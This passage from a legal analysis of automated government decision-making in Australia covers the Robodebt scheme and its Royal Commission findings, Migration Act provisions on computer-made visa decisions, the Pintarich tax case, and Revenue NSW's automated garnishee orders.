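The scheme had other legal gaps. The letters told people "You need to tell us", but the department did not issue them as notices under any of the provisions that let it require information. The 10% penalty was lawful only if the person had failed to report a change in income, and averaging could not prove that either.

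### How the scheme survived the warnings

Lawyers at Social Services gave the 2014 advice. In February 2015 Human Services officials passed on the warning to the ministers responsible, in a brief stating that the proposal would need legislative change. By early March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislative change was needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March.

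In September 2016 the online system expanded from a limited release to about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. Within months the news media were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and asked about the legal basis. Social Services supplied a new in-house advice that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", but the advice cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, officials handed it over and falsely said that the proposal had since changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the program's business rules accurately captured the legislative requirements, and ministers cited that conclusion in response to critics for the next two years.

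In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

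Merits review did not stop the scheme. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. In 2018 a member relied on an article by Carney, a former tribunal member, that criticised averaging on legal grounds. Social Services then asked an outside law firm for advice. The firm's draft, which arrived in August 2018, described averaging as impermissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it.

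Court proceedings forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated the debt to zero, which avoided a ruling, but it agreed to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. The government settled Amato's case, and on 19 November, nearly five years after the first warning, it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

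### How many people and how much money

The government planned 866,857 compliance reviews for the first three financial years. It expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Recipients brought a class action over the debts, and the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*). The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

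Recipients began the class action on the day of the November 2019 announcement, and it led to two settlements. The first, in 2021, required the government to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly as interest to people whose money it had held. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* summarises the terms, which also included court declarations that some of the decisions were invalid. Press reports of much larger settlements appear to include the refunds and cancelled debts.

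The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the applicants did not have in 2021. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set aside the first settlement and approved a new one. The parties had proposed a further A$548.5 million, according to the court's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) to group members.

The scheme had cost the government a net A$565.195 million by the time of the Royal Commission, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The second settlement would roughly double that. These sums do not measure the distress of people who received demands for money they did not owe. The press was already reporting a young man's suicide in early 2017.

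### What the Royal Commission found about human intervention

Holmes concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm", as quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. The system would keep applying its coded rules until a person changed them, and the department issued debts based on wrong data without any review. Raymond Sun, a lawyer interviewed in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the message as "There should have been a human in the loop."

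The legal fault in Robodebt was using the tax office figure to raise a debt when a person did not respond. Staff did the same in the manual version the department ran in 2015, and their involvement did not make the debts any better founded. The older reviews were safer because officers had to look for evidence and had the power to demand it from employers. They were also slower, covering 20,000 files a year, while the automated system sent that many letters in a week. At the slower pace, a bad rule would have harmed far fewer people before somebody won a case against it.

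Officials also had control of the program in the ordinary sense. They chose its rules, could change or stop it, and paused it for improvements in early 2017. Some of them knew about the legal problem, which could be understood without any knowledge of software. Supervision failed because people with the relevant knowledge withheld it or did not act on it, and section 6A imposes no duty to disclose such knowledge or act on it.

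### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

Two of the Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decision-making. In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission said the government should consider legislating a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the government agreed to consider this. The Commission also said that people should have a clear path to review when agencies automate decisions. It said agencies should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works, and should let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms.

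Publishing the business rules would probably have made the most difference to Robodebt. Recipients could not work out how the program had calculated their debts, since the notices gave no explanation. Outside experts who did understand the method, such as Carney, saw the legal problem. A clear path to review would have done less on its own, because recipients could already seek review and the department disregarded the results. The Commission therefore also recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish significant first-instance social security decisions, and that Social Services have a system for bringing important ones to its secretary's attention.

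Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The Administrative Review Council had proposed an independent scrutiny panel in 2004, and Jobberns and Guihot support regular audits because the Ombudsman mostly acts after complaints. Errors later emerged in automated jobseeker payments too, which strengthens the case for checking systems before people complain. However, Jobberns and Guihot also cite Mona Sloane's warning that audits can become "toothless reputation polishers". The Ombudsman's 2017 report helped the scheme's reputation in much the same way, even though the investigation was genuine. That year the department also engaged the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme, but never took receipt of its critical report.

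The proposed auditor would look at technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability. The recommendation does not mention lawfulness, the test that Robodebt failed. An auditor could reasonably treat an unlawful debt as unfair, but one who checked only whether the program followed its specification would have found that the program did its division correctly.

Neither recommendation requires a person to approve each decision or sets a standard of technical knowledge for the secretary. Other recommendations deal more directly with the human failures. The Commission wanted every Cabinet proposal for new spending to state whether it needed legislative change to be lawful, and to attach any legal advice on that question. It also wanted a statutory duty on department heads to ensure that their staff use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and better ways for frontline staff to pass on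 what they see.

Carney thinks the reforms since the Commission better protect individuals from violations of their rights. He finds them promising but untested against system-wide harm, and thinks they do little about the deeper structural reasons that governments build such schemes. Services Australia still includes section 6A in the provisions it lists for its staff.

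## Migration law: the program must function correctly

Under the *Migration Act 1958*, a program functions correctly only if its results are lawful. The Robodebt program would fail this test, even though its division was correct. If an officer certifies that a program did not function correctly, the minister may replace its decision with one that is better for the applicant. The *Migration Legislation Amendment (Electronic Transactions and Methods of Notification) Act 2001* introduced both rules. It received royal assent in the same month as the law that created section 6A, which contains neither rule.

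### Which decisions a program may make

Section 495A authorises the minister to use programs to make decisions, exercise powers and comply with obligations under the "designated migration law". This covers only part of the Act, mainly four subdivisions on visas: general provisions, applications, the procedure for handling applications, and grants. The subdivision on grants includes section 65, under which the minister grants or refuses a visa, so the Act allows programs to refuse visas too. Parliament left out section 48B, the minister's personal power to let someone apply again for a protection visa after a refusal.

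The minister can add other provisions of the Act or regulations to the list by legislative instrument, without a new Act. A Senate committee examined plans to automate decisions about visa holders' study of critical technology. According to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*, it asked Clare O'Neil, then the Home Affairs minister, for an assurance that a program would not fully automate discretionary decisions. The committee warned that predetermined criteria could fetter the discretion and found no explanation of why automation was necessary.

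Section 495A also covers steps that come before a visa application. In 2012 Senator Cash asked what authority there was for using the section in SkillSelect, the system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The Department of Immigration and Citizenship replied in *Question Taken on Notice* (2012) that the power to invite falls within the subdivision on applications.

Like section 6A, section 495A leaves control undefined, but the Migration Act does define what it means for a program to work.

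### A legal definition of a working program

Under section 271(5), a program is functioning correctly if its outcomes comply with the Act and the regulations and would be valid if the minister had reached them without the program. Both are legal tests, and neither refers to the program's code or specifications.

Suppose the regulations limited a visa to people aged 18 to 30, but the program's specification gave the upper limit as 35. A program that matched the specification and passed every test against it would still not be functioning correctly when it granted the visa to a 33-year-old, though it would be when it granted one to a 25-year-old. The Act allows for this difference because an officer certifies how a program functioned in relation to specified outcomes, at a specified time or over a specified period.

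The definition arguably also covers correct rules applied to wrong data, since it is based on outcomes and not their causes. A refusal based on a mistyped date of birth would not comply with the regulations, even if the code had no errors.

The second condition is harder to apply to an evaluative decision, because the decision's validity depends partly on how the minister reasoned, and the definition does not specify what reasoning to imagine. For example, a program might apply a fixed points score where the law requires judgment. If a careful minister could have reached the same result, the program arguably functioned correctly. But a minister who applied the score mechanically would have fettered the discretion, and on that comparison the program did not function correctly. This difficulty does not arise when the criteria are fixed.

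### How an officer proves it

Under section 271(1)(l), an officer can sign a certificate stating whether a program was functioning correctly. The certificate is prima facie evidence in court proceedings under the Act and before the Administrative Review Tribunal, so it can prove the point unless other evidence contradicts it. A certificate that the program was faulty helps the applicant. If the certificate says the program was functioning correctly, it helps the department defend the decision, and the applicant has to find evidence against it without being able to inspect the program.

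Section 271 does not require the officer to test the program before signing a certificate, or to have technical or legal training. In practice, an officer could not responsibly sign without knowing what the program did and what the law required, or getting advice from people who knew. This is probably the closest migration law comes to expecting such knowledge of an official, but the expectation is indirect, and the section does not oblige anyone to issue a certificate.

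### Replacing a decision in the applicant's favour

Section 495B gives the minister a substitution power. It is available only if all of these conditions hold:

- an officer's certificate relates to the program and to the decision in question;
- the certificate states that the program was not functioning correctly;
- the minister could have made the new decision under the same provision as the old one;
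- the new decision is more favourable to the applicant.

The power applies despite any other federal law or rule of common law, presumably to override the principle that officials cannot decide again once they have made a final decision. The minister has no duty to consider substituting a decision, even if the applicant asks. Some other Acts give officials wider powers to substitute decisions.

The last condition means the department cannot use section 495B to take back a visa that a faulty program granted. The minister would need grounds under the Act's separate cancellation powers. This protects people who have relied on a visa by travelling or taking a job, but some people who did not meet the criteria may keep their visas.

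### What the department automates

The Department of Home Affairs' *FOI Request*, a reply to a freedom of information request in 2021, gives the number of visas that programs granted. These are the figures for the main visa types in 2018–19, the last full financial year before the pandemic.

| Visa | Applications finalised | Granted automatically | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Travel Authority | 2,739,290 | 2,721,001 | 99% |
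| Visitor | 2,304,471 | 223,280 | 10% |
| eVisitor | 928,429 | 787,076 | 85% |
| Student | 457,119 | 34,933 | 8% |
| Maritime crew | 287,914 | 201,730 | 70% |
| Working holiday | 184,956 | 103,716 | 56% |
| Five-year resident return | 184,036 | 101,570 | 55% |
| All types in the reply | 7,183,111 | 4,178,343 | 58% |

The shares can change quickly. Programs granted 7% of the resident return applications finalised in 2010–11, 16% in 2016–17 and 55% in 2018–19. The department did not automate citizenship decisions, although Parliament had authorised it to in the same 2001 law.

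Every automated decision in the table is a grant. The department said its systems are designed so that they cannot refuse a visa, and it repeated this in October 2025 in a statement reported by The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*. Programs still granted some visas, including student visas, but a visa officer made every refusal. In the second half of 2025 the department finalised nearly 5.2 million applications and refused about 7% of them, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *The Administration of the Immigration and Citizenship Programs* (2026). That comes to roughly 360,000 refusals for officers to make in six months.

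A program can influence a refusal without making it. The department uses what it calls risk settings to decide how closely to examine a group of applications, and it does not disclose the criteria. The Koala News pointed out that the department's statement did not make clear whether officers reach their own view or accept a recommendation to refuse. Under section 497 of the Act, a delegate who grants or refuses visas must personally make the decision but need not personally do any of the other work.

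SkillSelect complicates this further, because skilled workers who never receive an invitation may be unable to apply for the visa they want. They lose that opportunity even though there is no application for an officer to refuse.

The Department of Home Affairs uses image processing to help move passengers through the border, according to its *AI Transparency Statement* (2025). The department promised human monitoring, verification and intervention for all outputs of its AI systems, and a data and AI literacy program for its workforce. It named its Chief Data Officer as the accountable official for AI, whereas section 495A of the Migration Act puts computer programs used for visa decisions under the minister's control. The department's commitments come from government policy, not the Act, and the statement does not explain how a person intervenes when a passenger passes through an automated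 gate. The department published an updated *AI Transparency Statement* (2026) in March 2026.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a traveller applies online for an eVisitor visa to attend a wedding in Sydney. The program checks the application against the criteria and grants the visa because the traveller meets them all. Under the deeming rule, the decision is the minister's.

If the traveller declares an old conviction, and the program cannot grant the visa on the information it has, it cannot refuse the visa. The case goes to an officer, who acts as the minister's delegate and can grant or refuse the visa. If the program referred the case by mistake, the traveller waits longer, but the officer can still grant the visa.

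A year later, staff discover that the program has been misreading one of the criteria. What happens next depends on who made the decision and what it was:

- If the program granted a visa that it should not have granted, section 495B does not help the department, because a refusal would not be more favourable.
- If an officer refused the visa after relying on the program's wrong analysis, section 495B does not help the traveller, because it applies only to decisions that a program made. The traveller has to seek review, if it is available, or apply again.
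- If the program itself had refused the visa, an officer could certify the fault and the minister could grant the visa. But the department's programs cannot refuse.

The substitution power therefore mainly protects people against refusals, which the department does not let its programs make. The department said the minister had not used the power between January 2010 and July 2021 because its systems could only grant visas, so a more favourable decision was impossible. That slightly overstates the point, because visas can carry conditions and time limits. A faulty program might grant a shorter stay than the applicant was entitled to, and a longer stay would be more favourable.

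The department has chosen to leave refusals to humans, but section 495A does not require this, so a future minister could automate them without asking Parliament to change the section. Applicants would then depend on the power in section 495B to correct a faulty refusal, and on any rights of review they had.

### Who would notice a fault

Between January 2010 and July 2021, officers issued no certificates on whether a program was functioning correctly. In the financial years 2010–11 to 2020–21, programs granted about 33.6 million visas. The absence of certificates does not show that the programs were free of faults, because an officer has reason to certify a fault only after someone finds one, and people who receive a visa seldom have a reason to complain about how they got it. Regular checks on a sample of grants would find such faults, but sections 271, 495A and 495B do not require any.

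People who receive an unfavourable decision may not suspect that a program was involved. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner reviewed agencies with authority to automate decisions and, for 74% of them, could not tell from public sources whether they were doing so.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) shows that noticing the fault is not always enough. It describes the case of a man identified as Mr D, whose bridging visa let him stay lawfully while the department dealt with his application for a protection visa. The department had refused that application, but one division of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set the refusal aside and sent the case back. Three months later another division, handling his family's applications, found that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the first had already dealt with his case. The department's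 records noted the finding but not the reason. An automated process then applied a rule meant for people who had not properly applied for review, and ended his bridging visa in October 2023.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which contained the information it needed to see the mistake. The department told Mr D to apply for a new bridging visa. It rejected his first application because it wrongly believed he had no valid protection visa application in progress. It rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, which was unreasonable because the department should have revoked it. When he complained, the department told him that a decision on an application could not be reviewed and that he should stop making fresh complaints about the matter. His employer had suspended him and the family had no income. The department granted his third application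 more than two months after his previous visa ended.

The department says that a person makes every refusal, but the case shows that an automated process can also take away a visa that someone already has. It is unclear whether section 495B could have helped Mr D. The Ombudsman called what happened an unlawful decision, but the department described the visa as "ceasing". If the regulations ended the visa automatically, there was arguably no decision to replace. If there was a decision, and section 495A covered it, an officer would still have had to certify that the program was not functioning correctly, and officers were telling Mr D to stop complaining at the time.

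The Ombudsman's six recommendations included apologies, information about compensation, better recording of tribunal outcomes, and a review of the delay and of the safeguards on automated decisions. None involved a certificate or a substituted decision. The department agreed to all six. The Ombudsman also urged other agencies to check an automated result whenever there is a serious question about it, which the Migration Act's rules on computer programs do not require.

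## Pintarich: a tax letter that no official decided

When the Department of Home Affairs described Mr D's visa as "ceasing", it left open whether anyone had made a decision. The Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia faced a similar question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer had typed details into a computer, which produced a letter that the officer never read. The court held by two judges to one that the letter did not prove a decision to waive interest, because no official had reached one.

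### The letter and the payment

Joseph Pintarich had not lodged tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for A$1,156,787.72, made up of about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in general interest charge, the interest on unpaid tax. Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act lets the Commissioner of Taxation remit (waive) this interest, and Pintarich's accountant asked for a full waiver.

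The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February 2015 "it will all be over and done with". In his note of the call, Celantano wrote that the office wanted the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich asked for the terms in writing so he could take them to his bank.

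Celantano then filled in the fields of a bulk letter template, one of hundreds the office had. The system generated the letter and sent it from another location. The letter, dated 8 December, bore a Deputy Commissioner's signature block and included the words "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", with a deadline of 30 January 2015. It gave this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to the deadline. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter.

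The sum was about A$17,000 more than the tax alone. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid on time. When his accountant inquired three weeks later, Celantano replied that the office was still reviewing the request to waive the interest. The accountant answered that Pintarich had "absolutely no capacity to borrow any further funds".

In May 2015 the office waived some interest because of its own delay but refused the rest of the request. It gave Pintarich 14 days to pay A$344,604.90. In August it told him that it had issued the December letter "in error". After another application, it waived part of the interest in May 2016, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. It refused to waive the rest, and pointed out that later statements of account had shown the interest still owing. It had issued three of those statements before he paid.

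### What the majority decided

Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set aside the May 2016 decision. He argued that the Deputy Commissioner had already used the power to waive interest, in December 2014, and could not use it again to reach a less generous result. Both sides accepted that he would win if the Deputy Commissioner had decided to waive interest in December 2014. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), Justice Tracey found that there was no such decision. He thought the letter most naturally meant that the lump sum covered the tax and only the interest that would build up before the deadline.

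On appeal, all three judges thought the more natural reading of the letter was Pintarich's, that he would owe nothing more on the account if he paid the lump sum by the deadline. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still dismissed the appeal. They held that a decision to waive interest under section 8AAG needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter could serve as the outward expression, but Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He had decided only to give Pintarich time to pay. He believed he had no authority to waive more than A$75,000, although he could have waived the whole amount.

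The judges took the test from *Semunigus* (1999), a refugee case in which Justice Finn described a decision as a conclusion reached by a mental process and then made final by an overt act. In that case, a tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to staff, and further submissions arrived later that day. The dispute was about the overt act, as nobody doubted that the member had reached a conclusion. The majority in *Pintarich* acknowledged that the dispute before them was different but saw no reason why Finn's description should not apply to section 8AAG. They also accepted that it might not suit every issue.

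The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair and might make it harder for people to rely on official letters. They thought such cases were unlikely to arise often, and expected that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

During the hearing the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue contract or estoppel instead. Estoppel is a rule that can stop someone going back on a statement another person has relied on. He did, but they refused to let him because the Deputy Commissioner might have run the trial differently if Pintarich had raised these arguments earlier. In October 2018 the High Court declined to hear a further appeal, which it thought had insufficient prospects of success, according to Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018).

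### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have asked whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether "the world at large" would understand it as a decision. Celantano had been given the request, had authority to grant it, and caused a letter to go out in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Kerr saw this as no different from dictating a letter, getting back a wrong version and signing it without checking. A court order that doesn't express what the judge intended is still a decision, though it can be corrected. Kerr's test has limits, so people could safely ignore a tax demand issued by a dog catcher.

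Kerr relied on a Western Australian case about two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The Court of Appeal held that by granting one, the shire had refused the other, even if nobody had considered refusing it. The majority in *Pintarich* replied that the polo case was about access to review, whereas their case was about whether an official had exercised a power.

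Kerr's main objection was that an agency could disown a decision it had sent out by pointing to a difference between the officer's thoughts and the officer's words. The Deputy Commissioner could have argued that Celantano had made a decision so legally flawed that the office was free to make it again, but chose not to. Because that argument is available, treating the letter as a decision would not necessarily bind the office to every mistake.

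Kerr also thought the usual description of a decision might be becoming "an artefact of the past". Government departments were already using automated systems for bulk decisions, with people involved only if someone sought review. Kerr therefore said the legal concept "cannot be static" and must allow for decisions made without human mental input. Kerr doubted that cases like Pintarich's would stay rare as human and automated work became more dependent on each other.

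### Who bears the cost of an unread letter

The computer in this case assembled a letter from a template and did not decide whether to waive interest. A person was involved throughout. Celantano spoke to the taxpayer, considered the payment arrangement and entered the details. He would probably have noticed the error if he had read the letter before it went out.

Under the majority's test, the tax office benefited from not checking the letter, because it could still collect the interest by showing that no official had considered the sentence about it. Under Kerr's test, the agency that chose the template would bear the loss from an unread letter, which would give it a reason to check. In the majority's favour, however, Parliament allowed the Commissioner to waive this interest only if satisfied of certain matters, such as the reasons for the late payment, and nobody had yet reached a view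 on them. If the letter counted as a valid decision, a badly worded template could give away public revenue without anyone applying those conditions.

The test could also work against an agency. If a penalty needs an official's decision and no official reached a conclusion, the person affected might argue that the agency never exercised the power. The same argument could be made when an official approves orders in bulk, as happened with New South Wales fines.

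### Whether a court can review a program's output

*Pintarich* matters more widely because the main federal statute on court challenges, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, requires a person to show a decision of an administrative character made under an enactment. *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (Ng, 2021) argues that an official who merely uses a program's output still goes through a mental process, so a court can review the result. If a program acts alone, there is unlikely to be a decision in the majority's sense. Agencies might then have a "perverse incentive" to automate to avoid judicial review.

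Ng treats the majority's test as an interpretation of the 1977 Act, but the majority stated it for decisions to waive interest under section 8AAG. They said that earlier cases on the 1977 Act were of limited help, if any. The risk is still real, because an agency could use the judgment to argue that a program's output is not a "decision" under the 1977 Act, but the judgment does not settle the point.

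Section 75(v) of the Constitution offers another way to seek judicial review, although it is awkward to use where no formally appointed person made the decision. Ng suggests that a court might still be able to review what the responsible officer did, because the section applies to officers regardless of how they reach decisions. As of 2021, no case had settled this.

Ng would amend the 1977 Act so that "decision" includes one that an automated system makes wholly or partly. This one amendment would avoid having to change every Act that authorises a program. *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article that uses *Pintarich* as its case study, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision". David Tan, in an article whose abstract appears on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), proposes that an algorithm's output can be a decision if outsiders would understand the supervising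 agency's conduct as the product of a thinking person. This is close to Kerr's test.

### What a deeming rule can and cannot fix

Kerr mentioned section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act, which treats a program's decision as the agency's own. Social security and migration law have similar deeming rules. Where such a rule applies, a person challenging the result probably does not have to prove that an official thought about the case, and the agency would find it hard to argue that no decision was made.

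A deeming rule would probably not have helped Pintarich, because it applies to decisions that a program makes, and the template system had not decided anything about interest. It may not help someone whose case an official has rubber-stamped either. If the official is formally the decision-maker, there is no decision by a program to attribute to them, but they may not have gone through the mental process that the majority required. A fully automated refusal could then be easier to challenge than one that an official signed.

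It is also unclear how much a deeming rule attributes to the official. Some powers depend on the official's state of mind, such as being satisfied that a waiver would be fair. The usual wording treats the program's decision as the official's but does not mention the official's satisfaction. A court could read the rule as covering that satisfaction too, since the authority to automate such powers would otherwise be of little use. But it could also hold that the program's decision is invalid because nobody had the required state of mind.

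Without a deeming rule, the person affected may face a circular problem. Their best argument might be that no law allowed a program to make the decision, but to raise it under the 1977 Act they must first show that there was a decision.

### How later cases have treated the test

The Full Court returned to the subject in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026). The eSafety Commissioner, the federal online safety regulator, can order a platform to remove material that abuses an Australian adult, and an affected user can seek merits review of the order. In June 2024 an officer, Caruana, concluded that a post by Celine Baumgarten on X did not meet the legal definition of such material. Caruana still sent a complaint about the post through X's portal for legal requests, and X blocked it in Australia 73 minutes later.

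The Commissioner relied on *Pintarich* to argue that the tribunal had nothing to review, because Caruana had never reached a conclusion to give a removal notice. In February 2026 all three judges rejected this argument. They held that Caruana had made a decision of some kind, since she had thought about what to do and then done it. The tribunal could determine what kind of decision it was from the objective facts, including her choice of portal and how X understood the message. Her own intention was relevant but not conclusive.

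The court drew on *Lawlor* (1979), in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could review a customs official's cancellation of a warehouse licence even though the official had no power to cancel it. A "purported" decision, one that appears to use a statutory power, is enough for merits review. The court also drew on *Amir* (2022), which concerned when a Medicare official had decided to review a doctor's services. The official had told staff in an internal email before notifying the doctor, but the court in *Amir* held that the decision was made only when the doctor was notified. It focused on the outward expression of the official's state of mind, not the state of mind itself.

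The court did not overrule *Pintarich*. Chief Justice Mortimer and Justice Beach found nothing in the majority's reasons directly inconsistent with their own, and declined to discuss Kerr's scenarios of decisions without human thought. Justice Horan explained that Baumgarten needed only a purported decision to bring her case before the tribunal, while Pintarich needed more than that because he wanted to prevent the tax office from using its power again.

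Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Boughey (2026) suggests in *The Government is not the same as us* that agencies may no longer be able to avoid review by arguing that an automated output involved no human mental process. If people would reasonably take the output to be a decision, it may not matter that no official considered it. In *Actions speak louder than intent*, the law firm Moray & Agnew finds the two cases hard to reconcile and advises treating *Pintarich* "with caution".

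Boughey's suggestion is plausible, but the court did not have to adopt it, because Caruana had thought about the complaint before she acted. The case also concerned merits review, so it does not settle the meaning of "decision" in the 1977 Act. The ruling mainly helps people who want a tribunal to undo something an agency has done to them. Someone in Pintarich's position, who wants to hold the agency to a favourable letter, would still have to show that an official reached the conclusion in it, or bring a claim in contract or estoppel from the start.

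## New South Wales fines: approving garnishee orders in bulk

The mental-process test in *Pintarich* favoured the tax office, but it counted against the government when lawyers in New South Wales applied it to Revenue NSW, a state agency that was taking money from people's bank accounts. By then, the agency had put an official in charge of approving the program's work, thousands of cases at a time.

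### How the state collects a fine from a bank account

A garnishee order requires someone who owes money to a debtor to pay it to the creditor instead. A bank owes its customers the money in their accounts, so an order to the bank lets the creditor collect from the debtor's account. At one time only courts could make these orders. Since 1998 the head of Revenue NSW, as Commissioner of Fines Administration, has been able to make them for unpaid fines without going to court or warning the debtor first.

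By that stage the person should have received a penalty notice, a reminder and an enforcement order, and has usually lost a driver licence or vehicle registration. Under section 71 of the Fines Act 1996, enforcement action "is to be taken" if the fine remains unpaid 21 days after the Commissioner directed the transport agency to impose that sanction. The Commissioner can seize property, register a charge on land or make a garnishee order. Under section 73 the Commissioner "may" make a garnishee order, but only if "satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against the person. Unlike the federal Acts with authorising provisions, the Fines Act does not mention computer programs.

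Revenue NSW automated garnishee orders in January 2016. *Annexure A* (2021), a case study published with the NSW Ombudsman's special report *The new machinery of government*, describes the system in detail, and Revenue NSW agreed that the description was accurate. A rules-based program applied more than 130 rules to over 120 pieces of information about each person and chose the next enforcement step. Every night the system sent the four largest banks a file of names, birth dates, addresses and amounts. No official had to approve an order to these banks before it went out.

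The agency issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The 2018–19 orders covered only about 237,500 people, or nearly seven orders each, because the program often had no information on where someone banked and tried one bank after another. The agency recovered A$10.1 million through garnishee orders in 2012–13 and A$11.5 million in 2019–20, when it suspended the system for the last three months. The number of orders therefore grew far more than the money recovered. The program still favoured garnishee orders because each one cost almost nothing to send.

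### Complaints and the first changes

People typically learned of an order when they noticed money missing from their account. Some found out at a supermarket checkout, and others could not buy a ticket home. Some lived entirely on welfare payments and were left with nothing. Complaints that the NSW Ombudsman could act on rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15, according to its later investigation report, *Revenue NSW* (2024). At first, neither the complainants nor the Ombudsman's staff knew that a program was involved.

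In August 2016 Revenue NSW began instructing banks to leave at least A$447.70 in each account. Parliament later made a minimum balance compulsory, and the minimum had risen to A$587.50 by April 2024. Requests for refunds fell from 1,963 in 2015–16 to 870 the following year.

In September 2018 the agency added a machine-learning system to identify people who were probably vulnerable, for example because of homelessness, mental illness or acute hardship. The system learned from data on about 60,000 people the agency already knew to be vulnerable. The agency reported 96% accuracy, although this figure alone does not show how many vulnerable people the system missed. The program stopped issuing orders against anyone the system rated at least 35% likely to be vulnerable, which excluded about 2,800 people from the process in November 2018.

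The Ombudsman still doubted that the Fines Act allowed a program to make the orders, and in December 2018 suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice. The agency instead added an official to the process in March 2019. It believed this removed any legal doubt and made the advice unnecessary.

### The traffic-light report

From then on, the program produced a single report each day on everyone it had selected. The report listed eleven criteria that people had to meet, such as being aged between 18 and 70, and sixteen that would exclude them, such as being bankrupt, in custody or dead. Each criterion had a green or red light beside it. If all the lights were green, an official approved the orders and the system sent them to the banks. The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people.

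The program had already applied the same criteria when it selected these people, so the lights should always have been green. A red light meant that someone had made a coding error or that the report and the program applied different criteria. Staff would remove the affected file and ask the analytics team to investigate. In the March 2020 example, a company that the automated process was not supposed to handle had a red light, and staff referred it to another team.

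The report could therefore expose some faults in the program, but it gave the official no reason to look at any person whose lights were green, even though it came with a spreadsheet of the raw data.

### Counsel's advice on the power and the discretion

The Ombudsman commissioned an opinion from two barristers, James Emmett SC and Myles Pulsford, who delivered it in October 2020. The Act gives the power to make garnishee orders to the Commissioner, who can delegate it to public servants. The Commissioner can delegate only three procedural functions, such as serving notices, to "any person". Counsel concluded that Parliament meant an individual public servant to make each garnishee order. Between January 2016 and March 2019 nobody did, and counsel could not identify any human decision-maker.

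The lack of an authorising provision did not by itself rule out using a program, but section 73 requires the Commissioner, or a public servant acting under the Commissioner's authority, to be satisfied of something and then to exercise a discretion. Counsel cited the *Pintarich* test and advised that, without an amendment, an official could not treat a program's output as conclusive or approve orders in advance on condition that the program later produced certain results. The fully automated version was therefore unlawful.

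The March 2019 change solved the first problem, provided that the approving official held the proper delegation, because no order could now be issued without that person's approval. Counsel doubted that it solved the others. They accepted that one official could consider many people at once, and could even decide not to open the individual files, for instance because they would make the order however old or poor the person was. But counsel said the official had to think about what kind of information they were ignoring and have a rational basis for believing that it would not change the result, so it was not enough to approve the batch because the lights were green.

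Counsel could not tell from the documents which of these the officials were doing. Counsel also acknowledged that the failure might not invalidate the orders. A court normally asks whether following the law could have led the official to a different decision, and here the Act all but required some form of enforcement.

The report's labels were also a problem. One criterion was "Period for Issue after EN", with a limit of 21 days. Counsel wondered whether this meant the 21 days in section 71, and whether the officials understood it that way. A government lawyer who later advised Revenue NSW presumed that it meant the section 71 period. According to explanations the agency added in 2022, EN stood for "examination notice", a different step in debt recovery.

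### Two opinions on a tick box

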